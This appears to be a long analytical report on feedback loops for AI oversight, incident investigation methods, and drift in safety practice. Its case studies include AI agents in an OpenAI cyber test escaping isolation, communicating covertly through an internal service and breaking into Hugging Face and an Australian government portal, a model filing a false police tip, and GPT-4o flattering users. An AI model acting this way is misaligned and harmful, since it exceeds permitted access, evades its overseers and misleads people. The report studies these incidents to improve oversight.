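The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and limits Nolla to the uses in its approved proposal. It also forbids the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm, which keeps the courts available as a source of feedback.

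Utah had already designed a similar loop for Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires the company to report monthly on matters such as how often physicians agree with the AI, and to pass on complaints and any adverse health outcomes it learns of. Patients can also complain directly to the state, so not all feedback goes through the company, unlike at Walkerton, where it went through the utility's manager. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

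A regulator with this power may still decide not to use it. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, Utah's medical licensing board challenged the renewal pilot, but the state's AI policy office declined to suspend it and found that the system was operating safely. The office had reports from the pilot, but it is also responsible for encouraging new uses of AI, which is a reason to give the medical board a formal role in any decision to continue. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, noted that Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and that Nolla's system might count as a medical device that needs federal review.

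### Waymo and the freeways

California controls driverless cars through permits. On 11 November 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways by restricting the company's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026).

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the ban followed incidents in which three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 and another tried to pass highway patrol officers controlling traffic on Highway 280. Earlier corrective measures had not stopped Waymo's cars from driving into construction zones. Waymo emphasised that the incidents at the Highway 101 site had caused no collisions or injuries.

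The DMV therefore acted on a hazard before it led to a loss. California's AI law, by contrast, counts a loss of control over a model as an incident only if someone is injured or killed. The DMV could also bar Waymo from freeways without taking its cars off city streets. The restriction will stay until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

The DMV's authority in this loop ends at the state border, and Waymo itself decided to pause freeway driving elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) adds that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California, so whatever Waymo changed after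 the first halt did not prevent another.

### What general-purpose deployment lacks

| | Utah's prescribing pilots | Waymo in California | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Acne treatment or prescription renewals | Driving on permitted roads | Almost anything the usage terms allow |
| Permission to operate | 12-month agreement | State permits | Usually none |
| How faults come to light | Physicians' reviews, complaints and required reports | Events on public roads, some of them filmed | Users' reports, the developer's monitoring and outside tests |
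| Who can stop one use | State AI policy office | DMV | Developer or deployer |

The defined task matters most, because the other features depend on it. A physician can judge whether a cream suits a patient, and a traffic officer can see that a car has entered a closed lane. Nobody can write a comparable test for everything a chatbot might do. A licence for the whole model would have to be very vague or very restrictive, and suspending it would also stop the uses that worked well. The EU's AI Office can withdraw a model from the market, but that is a poor way to fix a chatbot's wrong answers about registration deadlines.

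Regulators could license particular uses instead. A hospital that wanted a model to summarise patients' records would apply for permission, report omissions in the summaries to a health regulator, and require the developer by contract to respond. The regulator could then suspend the summaries without affecting the hospital's other uses of the model. Licensing would take time and money, which would burden small deployers most, so it makes sense only where a mistake could cause serious harm. It could also work for models with published weights, because the hospital would hold the licence even if the developer couldn't observe its copy.

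Licences for particular uses would not cover a voter who asks a general chatbot about a deadline. For such questions, a developer can create a defined task within the product. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes how ChatGPT now uses voting information from Democracy Works, the organisation behind TurboVote. Democracy Works compiles the information with election officials and monitors changes. Testers can check ChatGPT's answers against an official list, and someone is responsible for correcting the source when a date changes. OpenAI announced that the connection was live in the US on 20 October, so the October test, in which ChatGPT was wrong one time in ten, cannot establish how much the connection helps.

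## What does an AI incident look like when traced through the layers?

Analysts use STPA to look for unsafe control actions before anyone is harmed. After an incident, investigators can use two other methods to work from what went wrong up through the same layers, to the people and organisations that could have prevented it.

The AcciMap method originated with Rasmussen. The analyst draws the levels of Rasmussen's diagram, places each cause on the level where it arose, and connects causes to effects with arrows. If the upper levels stay empty, the investigation probably stopped too early. Researchers have drawn AcciMaps of the Walkerton outbreak, the SARS outbreak in Toronto and a gas plant explosion at Longford in Australia.

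CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's counterpart to STPA. Analysts reconstruct the control structure as it was at the time, then ask of each controller what it was responsible for, what it did, what model of the process it had, and why its action seemed sensible. The last question matters because people rarely mean to cause an accident, and telling them to "be more careful" doesn't change the situation that misled them.

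### Hugging Face, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they exchanged messages and got online. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

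The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | What happened | Who saw it, and how they understood it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training messaged each other and used the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of both; its interpretation is not public | Training continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal service as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
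| 5 July | The same service had broken down under the agents' activity | Responders found that agents had taken control of it; the leaders in charge did not grasp the importance of the messages | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed | OpenAI believed it had dealt with the problem | None |
| 8 July | Agents got online and messaged each other again | Nobody at OpenAI noticed | None |
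| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder | It shut the intruder out and announced the incident on 16 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face | OpenAI saw itself as a customer whose data might be at risk | It asked about its data |
| 19 July | A security tool raised another alert | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, but not yet to Hugging Face | They began stopping the test |
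| 20–21 July | The two companies compared their findings | OpenAI realised that its agents were the intruder | It blocked the test and announced its involvement |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI looked for other uses of the research model and its relatives | Staff found one more version still running on 29 July | OpenAI shut them all down |

OpenAI stopped the test nearly eight weeks after the first sighting and 22 days after the first alert. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. By then, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Hugging Face had long since contained the threat and the FBI knew about it.

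Even on 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the test. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, on OpenAI's own systems, so detection, decision and action together were too slow to protect those secrets.

### Why the warnings did not stop the tests

A CAST analyst would start with the team that saw the messages in May. OpenAI calls it only "an internal team", so outsiders cannot tell whether it could stop a training run, whom it was supposed to inform, or whether it informed anyone. People whose job is to train models might see such behaviour as a curiosity rather than a security breach, but only interviews could establish whether this team did.

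By 27 June, the on-call staff had linked the alert to ExploitGym and seen that the agents were using an internal service to communicate and to move through the network. OpenAI does not explain why the staff let the test continue, but they may have had a sensible reason. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so a security tool may well raise alerts during a normal run. If the staff also believed that the agents could not reach the outside world, the alert would have looked like a side effect of the test.

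On 5 July, the evidence was much clearer and staff reacted much more strongly. They took the service down, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But these steps addressed only the server, and part of the problem was in the model. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents could message each other, and later concluded that this training had probably reinforced the habit. The rebuild also happened to erase the messages, the most visible symptom of the problem. Agents found a new way to communicate the day after the tests resumed.

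The responders of 27 June had seen the message board. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that it existed or what the communication meant. The clearest fault in the control structure, visible even without hindsight, is that information the company already had did not reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests.

The test designers switched off safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products because they could not measure how well a model hacks if it refused to try. In later experiments, models were over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. But using all of these protections in every test would defeat the tests' purpose.

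Monitoring a model's reasoning need not make the model less capable. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but they did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company now requires them for all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. The rule on stopping and restarting runs addresses the decision of 7 July, but OpenAI has not yet said who approves a restart.

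### What hindsight adds

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter summary of the same date says "should have". The summary's wording admits a fault, not just that an earlier response was possible. CAST discourages analysts from relying on either phrase, because once the outcome is known, the right choice looks more obvious than it was at the time.

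To judge the advice of 27 June fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had handled and how many had turned out to be harmless. Stopping a test is worthwhile if:

**probability that the alert is serious × cost of missing a serious one > cost of stopping**

If one alert in 200 is serious, stopping every time would interrupt 199 harmless tests for each dangerous one. That would still be the right policy if missing the dangerous one did more than 200 times as much harm as a short interruption. The break-in led to weeks of paused research at OpenAI and a major security response at Hugging Face, so the policy might well be justified. But the on-call staff could not have known in June how much harm would follow, and it is unfair to expect each of them to make this calculation alone at short notice when managers can set the rule in advance.

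OpenAI also found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company already knew what to look for. A harder test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had never seen and would count false alarms. An alert alone would not have been enough, since people had received one on 27 June and let the test run.

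### The same incident on Rasmussen's levels

CAST explains individual decisions well. An AcciMap makes it easier to see what lay behind several of them at once:

| Level | What contributed |
|---|---|
| Government and regulators | No law clearly required OpenAI to report the warning signs of May and June |
| Company | Monitoring of models' reasoning concentrated on other work, especially internal coding |
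| Management | The rules for escalating, stopping and restarting did not fit misbehaviour by agents |
| Staff | Knowledge of the message board did not reach the leaders who needed it |
| The work | Persistent agents spent a long time on tasks that were sometimes impossible, and shared a service through which they could communicate |

The lowest level matters more than it might seem to. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an unsolvable task had no accepted way to give up, and OpenAI is now training its models to report such tasks or stop. Checking the tasks beforehand would have removed some of the pressure on agents without changing the model or the security system.

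The arrows between levels are less certain than the entries. Unclear rules plausibly led to the advice of 27 June, since OpenAI acknowledges that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. But nobody has published evidence that the on-call staff consulted a rule and found it unclear. The top row is also open to dispute, because a duty to report in May would have helped only if the team that saw the messages had recognised them as worth reporting.

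### What the outside reviewers were asked

OpenAI brought in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on site and published their findings the same day OpenAI published its own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack.

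OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records that the reviewers read were from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI intended them for release?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
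6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

None of these is about OpenAI's staff. The decisions of 27 June and 5–7 July fall within the agreed period, but the reviewers were not asked who made them or why. The review also excluded the events in training from May onwards, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of safeguards, and the company's investigation and planned repairs. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check it. Almost everything the public knows about the human side of the incident therefore comes from OpenAI.

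METR acknowledges other limits to the review. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. The reviewers had about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They noticed no deliberate deception by the model but could not rule it out. METR took no payment, but it admits that its wish not to deter other companies from inviting reviewers influenced some of its drafting choices.

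The review was narrow but still much better than none. It gave outsiders direct access to the agents' reasoning within weeks, and OpenAI twice invited the reviewers back to fill gaps in their data. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) had pointed out in early August that the review would not be a comprehensive root-cause investigation. The Decoder reports that METR itself wants independent investigations of that kind.

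State prosecutors may get further because they can compel a company to hand over records. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents. But staff who fear legal consequences may be less willing to explain what they misunderstood, which is the information CAST most needs.

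### Late news in Canberra and Philadelphia

Hugging Face itself found the intruder, partly with AI-based defences. IST warned that organisations with weaker defences might miss such an intruder. A few weeks later, it emerged that the Australian government had missed a similar intrusion.

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The government found no sign that the agent had accessed personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages released in parliament:

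| Stage | Length |
|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

OpenAI came across the breach while reviewing billions of past runs, so the first delay was a failure of detection. A legal deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, would not have shortened it. The second delay is harder to excuse because OpenAI already knew what its agent had done.

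The email went to an address for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, where staff found it in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They then spent several days confirming the weakness it described. That process would be reasonable for a tip from a stranger, but it was a poor way to learn that a foreign company's AI had entered a government system. A call to a senior official would probably have saved most of the nine days.

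Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and called the manner of the notification unacceptable, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). ABC News reports that he dated the breach to 18 July, but the released documents date it a month earlier. "July" is probably a slip, since it was still 18 June in the United States at the time of the breach. The later date would make OpenAI's delay look a month shorter than it was.

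Anthropic was also slow to detect and report a smaller incident. In July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police considered the two-month delay unacceptable. They had marked the tip as spam, which limited the harm but also gave them little reason to ask who had sent it. Only the developer could connect the tip to an AI model.

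People inside a company sometimes know of an incident that outsiders have not heard about. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks, but the feedback channel that reached the public was the news agency.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

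OpenAI had withdrawn a faulty model much faster in April 2025, when the fault was in a public product. It finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and could also validate their doubts, fuel their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI responded by changing the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

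Millions of people were using the model and could see the problem in its answers, and many complained publicly. OpenAI also had a working substitute, and it could reduce the harm within hours by changing the instructions, then carry out the slower withdrawal. In the ExploitGym tests, no customer was watching, so OpenAI had to rely on its own staff and monitors to detect that something was wrong.

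OpenAI published accounts of the GPT-4o update on 29 April and 2 May. The second describes the evidence the company had before release. The update did well in standard tests, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy internally for a while, but none of its release tests measured it, and the testers did not specifically flag it. The company released the update despite the testers' concerns because the test and trial results were favourable, a decision it later called wrong.

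The numbers were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The user trial also relied partly on such ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, the same bias affects both the training and the trial meant to catch mistakes in that training. The expert testers were a more independent source, though they could not quantify their concern.

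OpenAI had already published guidelines against sycophancy in its models. Anyone comparing those guidelines with the release tests could have seen beforehand that the company wasn't measuring one of its own safety constraints. It would be hindsight to claim that OpenAI should also have known how the update would turn out, because testers may have had similar doubts about many updates that caused no trouble, and a company that blocked all of those would release very little.

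OpenAI promised afterwards that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a launch, even when they rest on testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. This gives testers a recognised point before launch at which to object. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never going to be launched, so the team that saw strange messages in May 2026 had no such point at which to raise concerns.

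## Why do organisations drift toward unsafe operation?

OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts because its quantitative test results looked good. A company can recover from one such decision. Safety researchers worry more about drift, in which similar decisions, each sensible at the time, accumulate over years until ordinary work leaves little margin for error.

### Three boundaries

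Rasmussen pictured an organisation's current way of working as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically if the point crosses the first boundary, staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and the work is unsafe and may lead to an accident if it crosses the third.

Instructions always leave some choices open, so staff try different ways of doing the job. Rasmussen compared these small experiments to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. The experiments take on an overall direction because managers push for lower costs and staff prefer less effort. Both pressures lead away from the boundaries of cost and workload, so practice migrates toward the boundary of safe performance. Feedback about cost and effort is also much better than feedback about safety. A manager sees the savings in the monthly accounts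 and a worker gets home earlier, but neither notices a thinner safety margin.

Several layers of defence can make the migration harder to see. If someone skips a check, usually nothing happens, because the other checks still hold. How much one person can safely skip therefore depends on what everyone else is skipping. Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry carried too many passengers. Managers had moved the ship to a different route and put its crew under time pressure. Each group was trying to work efficiently, and none could see everything the others were doing.

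Rasmussen thought that if somebody prevents the final slip in such a case, another slip will very likely cause the accident later. That is plausible, but no investigation of a single accident can confirm it. He was also sceptical of safety campaigns and added safety margins. Campaigns push practice back from the boundary only while they continue, and people tend to use up any extra margin, for example by driving less cautiously once their cars have anti-lock brakes.

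### The limit that people actually work to

Nobody knows exactly where the boundary of safe performance lies. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) points out that only accidents give unambiguous information about it. Organisations therefore work to a more cautious limit of their own, which the paper calls the marginal boundary. When practice crosses this limit without causing an accident, people call it a near miss.

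The cautious limit can move too. One hospital had to cancel an operation with the patient already under anaesthetic because no intensive care bed had become free. Staff had once waited for a bed before starting, but now they routinely started in the expectation that one would become available. Cook and Rasmussen call this "flirting with the margin". If nothing bad happens, the limit gradually moves outward and the exception becomes normal practice. After a painful and well-publicised accident, the limit usually moves back sharply.

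An organisation that has slowly drifted close to the boundary may cross it suddenly because of something trivial. In another case, a patient could not leave the operating theatre because the recovery room was full. One recovery bed held a patient who should have been in intensive care, the intensive care bed held someone well enough for a ward, and the ward bed held a man waiting for a relative to take him home. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks, and under such conditions a late relative can delay surgery.

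### Challenger, the Black Hawks and the overseers

Rasmussen's pressures explain the direction of drift, but not why experts who record a warning stop treating it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this at NASA after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, that were supposed to stay undamaged in flight. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, an overview of research, NASA had found damage on 14 of the 24 earlier flights. Each of those shuttles had returned safely, so managers came to see the damage as acceptable and approved waivers. When Challenger launched on an unusually cold day, the seals failed completely.

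Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. People at NASA no longer saw the damage as a departure from the standard, and they were not hiding it. The evidence is a detailed history of one organisation, which can show that the process happens and how, but not how often. In 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after foam broke off the fuel tank and hit it during launch. Earlier flights had also lost foam, and NASA had treated this as a maintenance issue. The repetition makes Vaughan's account more convincing, especially because NASA had already been through the Challenger investigation.

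Scott Snook studied a 1994 incident in which two American fighter jets shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. He calls "the slow steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure" practical drift. Each unit adapts the common rules to its own work. This causes no trouble while the units rarely interact, but when they do, each may expect the other to follow the original rules.

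This kind of drift does not require cost pressure. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* draws the same contrast: Rasmussen explains drift by economic and workload pressures, while Snook explains it by local adaptation. An inspector who visited only one unit could find it working well. However, Snook's main evidence is a single event with many contributing causes, including a partial failure of the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, so it is hard to judge how much drift contributed to the outcome.

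Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) extends the idea to the people who are supposed to notice the drift. *The emergence of confused consensus*, a post on a pilots' forum, describes suppliers, regulators and managers sliding toward the boundary together with the operation they protect. A regulator who compares this year's practice with last year's will see only a small change, and may have approved last year's practice. In control terms, the controller's model of the process drifts along with the process itself. Dekker's account fits a layered control structure best but is the hardest to test, because if every layer moves, there may be no fixed point from which to measure the movement.

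### Turning the theory into a simulation

In 2021, Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's picture into a system dynamics model, a simulation built from feedback loops. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes the model and extends it to shipping companies. The model puts everything on one vertical scale, on which higher means safer, and merges cost and workload into a single efficiency boundary.

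| Variable | Meaning | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Operating point | How safe current practice is | Safety pressure raises it, and efficiency pressure lowers it |
| Excursion | A temporary dip in safety | Everyday variation and attempts to improve performance |
| Marginal safety boundary | The lowest level that the organisation accepts | It falls after a dip below it that causes no accident |
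| Efficiency boundary | The level that managers consider too costly | It falls as the organisation gets used to cheaper practice |

Two of the loops reinforce themselves. When practice dips below the accepted limit without an accident, the limit falls. This leaves practice further above the limit, which reduces the pressure to improve safety and allows the next dip to go deeper. Meanwhile, managers get used to the cheaper way of working and start to regard the old one as wasteful. In simulations, these loops are enough to produce the migration Rasmussen described. The simulations show that the verbal theory is consistent, but they are not evidence that real organisations behave this way.

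Nizar and colleagues again separated workload from cost, because a ship's crew may take shortcuts that managers on shore never hear about. They ran two scenarios 100 times each, one in which managers did not see the shortcuts and one in which they did. Over ten simulated years, there were on average 8.56 accidents in the first scenario and 4.99 in the second, a reduction of 42%. The reduction was 35% over one year and 41% over 15 years.

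These percentages do not predict what would happen on real ships, because the variables have no physical units and the researchers chose their values by assumption. Managers in the better scenario also automatically take account of what they learn. Before the Walkerton outbreak, Ontario's government ignored a report warning of the danger, so a real organisation with the same information could do much worse.

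### How a good month removes the warning

A simpler example shows how success can remove the signal that would prompt a company to restore a safety margin. Suppose a company's safety reviewers have ten spare hours a month for unexpected problems. These usually take three hours, but in one month in 50 a crisis raises the total to six. If the reviewers have fewer than six hours that month, a dangerous fault gets through and causes an accident.

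Managers see that some hours go unused, so they cut one each month. They restore all ten only after a scare, meaning a month in which the reviewers used every spare hour and only just coped:

**next month's hours = this month's hours − 1, or 10 after a scare**

Now suppose the reviewers get a better tool, which cuts the time for ordinary problems from three hours to one but doesn't help in a crisis. The table covers the months without a crisis.

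| Month | Spare hours | Unused without the tool | Unused with the tool | Enough for a crisis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 9 | Yes |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | No |
| 8 | 3 | 0 (scare) | 2 | No |
| 10 | 1 | Hours already restored | 0 (scare) | No |

Without the tool, the scare comes in month 8, and the reviewers could not have handled a crisis in three of the eight months. With the tool, it comes in month 10, and they could not have handled one in five of the ten. The monthly chance of an accident is therefore roughly:

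- **without the tool:** 3/8 × 1/50 = 0.75%
- **with the tool:** 5/10 × 1/50 = 1%

The tool makes ordinary work easier but accidents a third more likely. It would have made the company safer if managers had kept at least six spare hours. But in month 6 they see four unused hours and conclude that they can cut again, because they are judging the margin by what an ordinary month requires. To judge it correctly, they would need to know how many hours a crisis requires, which is why Rasmussen's preferred remedy was to make the boundary visible to the people working near it.

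The example also assumes, optimistically, that one scare restores the whole margin. In the simulation by Nizar and colleagues, a near miss causes an immediate correction but also lowers the accepted limit, because the organisation has learned that it can go that far without an accident.

### What a clean record can prove

Managers might defend the cuts by pointing to years without an accident. How much that record is worth depends on how many times an accident could have happened. If each trial, such as a flight or a batch of chemicals, carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of *n* trials without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ, as in Utah's prescribing pilot. To find the highest accident rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

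**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

**n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3**

**p ≈ 3/n**

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when *p* is small. The result is the 95% upper bound on the accident rate. After 300 trials without an accident, the bound is 1%. An organisation whose true accident rate is 1% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an accident. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would require about 3,000 trials without an accident.

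NASA had completed 24 safe shuttle flights before the Challenger accident. With no losses in 24 flights, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the loss rate is nearly 12%, so the record could not rule out losing one flight in nine. The damaged seals on 14 of those flights were much better evidence about the danger than the safe landings.

Drift makes a clean record even weaker evidence of safety, because the calculation assumes constant risk. If the accident rate is 0.1% per trial for 200 trials and then rises to 1%, the chance of completing 300 trials without an accident is still 30% (0.999²⁰⁰ × 0.99¹⁰⁰). Most of those trials took place when the organisation was safer, so they are weak evidence of its present risk.

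### Can drift explain any accident?

Investigators who look for broken rules after an accident almost always find some, because people rarely follow rules to the letter. Rasmussen noted that civil servants can strike simply by following the rules. Dekker wrote in 2004, as quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, that safe outcomes "may be preceded by as many procedural deviations as accidents are". Erik Hollnagel, who developed FRAM, argues that variation in how people work usually leads to a "drift to success", as they learn to handle situations the rules do not cover.

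Case studies of disasters leave out organisations that had no accident. Vaughan and Snook both started from a disaster, so we cannot tell from their work how many organisations loosened their rules in the same way and came to no harm. Suppose that investigators find shortcuts at nine out of ten plants that have had an accident, and also at nine out of ten plants that have not. The shortcuts would then be weak evidence of what caused the accidents.

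The theory is also flexible enough to fit almost any history. A slow decline in safety counts as drift, and a sudden collapse counts as "going solid", Cook and Rasmussen's term. If there was no accident, practice had not yet reached the boundary, and nobody knows where the boundary is until an accident happens. *Rasmussen and practical drift* replies to critics that drift includes changes in priorities and in how people see risk, as well as broken rules. That is fair, but it gives investigators even more ways to find drift after the fact.

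Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* proposes a set of standard feedback patterns that often lead to accidents. These can remind investigators to look beyond the last mistake. But an investigator with enough patterns to choose from will probably find one that fits, whether or not it caused the accident.

Still, hindsight cannot account for everything in the Challenger case. The seal standard, the damage and the waivers all existed before the launch, and anyone at NASA could have compared them. Hindsight did affect the choice of case, since few people would write a book about a programme that had granted similar waivers and never lost a vehicle. Not every accident involves drift, either. From the day it was installed, the batch reactor's control software could open the catalyst valve without cooling water.

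### What would count as evidence against it?

To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to define the safety margin and start measuring it before they knew which organisations would have accidents. Several results would then count against drift:

- Organisations under strong pressure to save money keep their margins as well as similar organisations under little pressure. Rasmussen would then be wrong about the cause.
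- Margins rise about as often as they fall during long periods without a scare. There would be variation but no migration.
- Limits do not loosen in quiet periods or tighten after well-publicised accidents, contrary to what Cook and Rasmussen describe.
- Organisations whose practice has moved furthest from their original standards have no more accidents than the rest. Hollnagel's "drift to success" would then describe most of the changes better.

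Comparing accident rates is the most important of these tests and the hardest to carry out. At an accident rate of 1%, a hundred trials produce one accident on average, so researchers would need a great many trials to tell a 1% rate from a 2% rate. Near misses are more common, but an organisation may stop recording them once it sees them as normal.

Even the margin can be hard to measure, and Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, discusses two reasons why in software. First, many useful measurements are shares of a total, and a share can change when safety doesn't. If a company spends 20 of its 100 weekly engineering hours on safety and then adds 60 hours of other work, the share for safety falls from 20% to 12.5% even though the safety work hasn't changed. Whether that is drift depends on whether the new work also needs checking. Second, software changes so often that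 a baseline may be out of date before the rare accident that would test it.

The effect of near misses is easier to study because researchers don't have to wait for a disaster. They would need dated records of exceptions, staffing and skipped checks from before and after each near miss. If the theory is right, exceptions should become rarer at first, while people correct course, and then tend to grow more common than they were before the near miss, even without an announced change in policy.

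## Are AI companies drifting?

Outsiders cannot count the exceptions an AI company grants or the checks it skips. They can compare successive versions of its safety framework, the published policy that links a model's capabilities to the safeguards it needs. If a new version is weaker, the company may be drifting, or it may have learned that the old rule was a bad one. Four tests help to tell which:

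- *Evidence.* Did the company learn something that made the old rule look wrong?
- *Compensation.* Did another control take over the work of the one it weakened?
- *Direction.* Do the changes run both ways, or do nearly all of them loosen the rules?
- *Competition.* Did the company tie the change to what its rivals were doing?

A good reason for one change does not rule out drift, because drift consists of steps that each seem reasonable. The direction of many changes is more informative than the reason for any one of them. Competition can justify a change, but in Rasmussen's account, pressure of this kind also moves practice toward the boundary, so a change tied to competition needs better support from the other tests.

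### What changed in three frameworks

| Revision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No release of a model above "medium" risk | OpenAI may release a model with "High" capability if its safeguards are adequate |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The safety case "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic must "temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind | On its recommended safeguards: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |

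Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had ended its "medium" limit. The change is smaller than the labels suggest, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, while "High" describes what a model can do before safeguards are applied. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, although its recent models had already reached "medium" on that scale.

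OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributes the revision to OpenAI's own testing, outside experts and lessons from the field. It says OpenAI now tracks only risks that meet five criteria, such as being measurable and severe. Rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse partly compensate for the loss of the persuasion tests, but the last two work only once people are using a model. OpenAI also expanded its safety work by starting to study new dangers such as sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in tests, and by introducing reports on how well its safeguards work.

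The revision also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, points out that the new framework appeared right before OpenAI released o3. The timing is a reason to ask whether the release influenced the rules, but does not show that it did.

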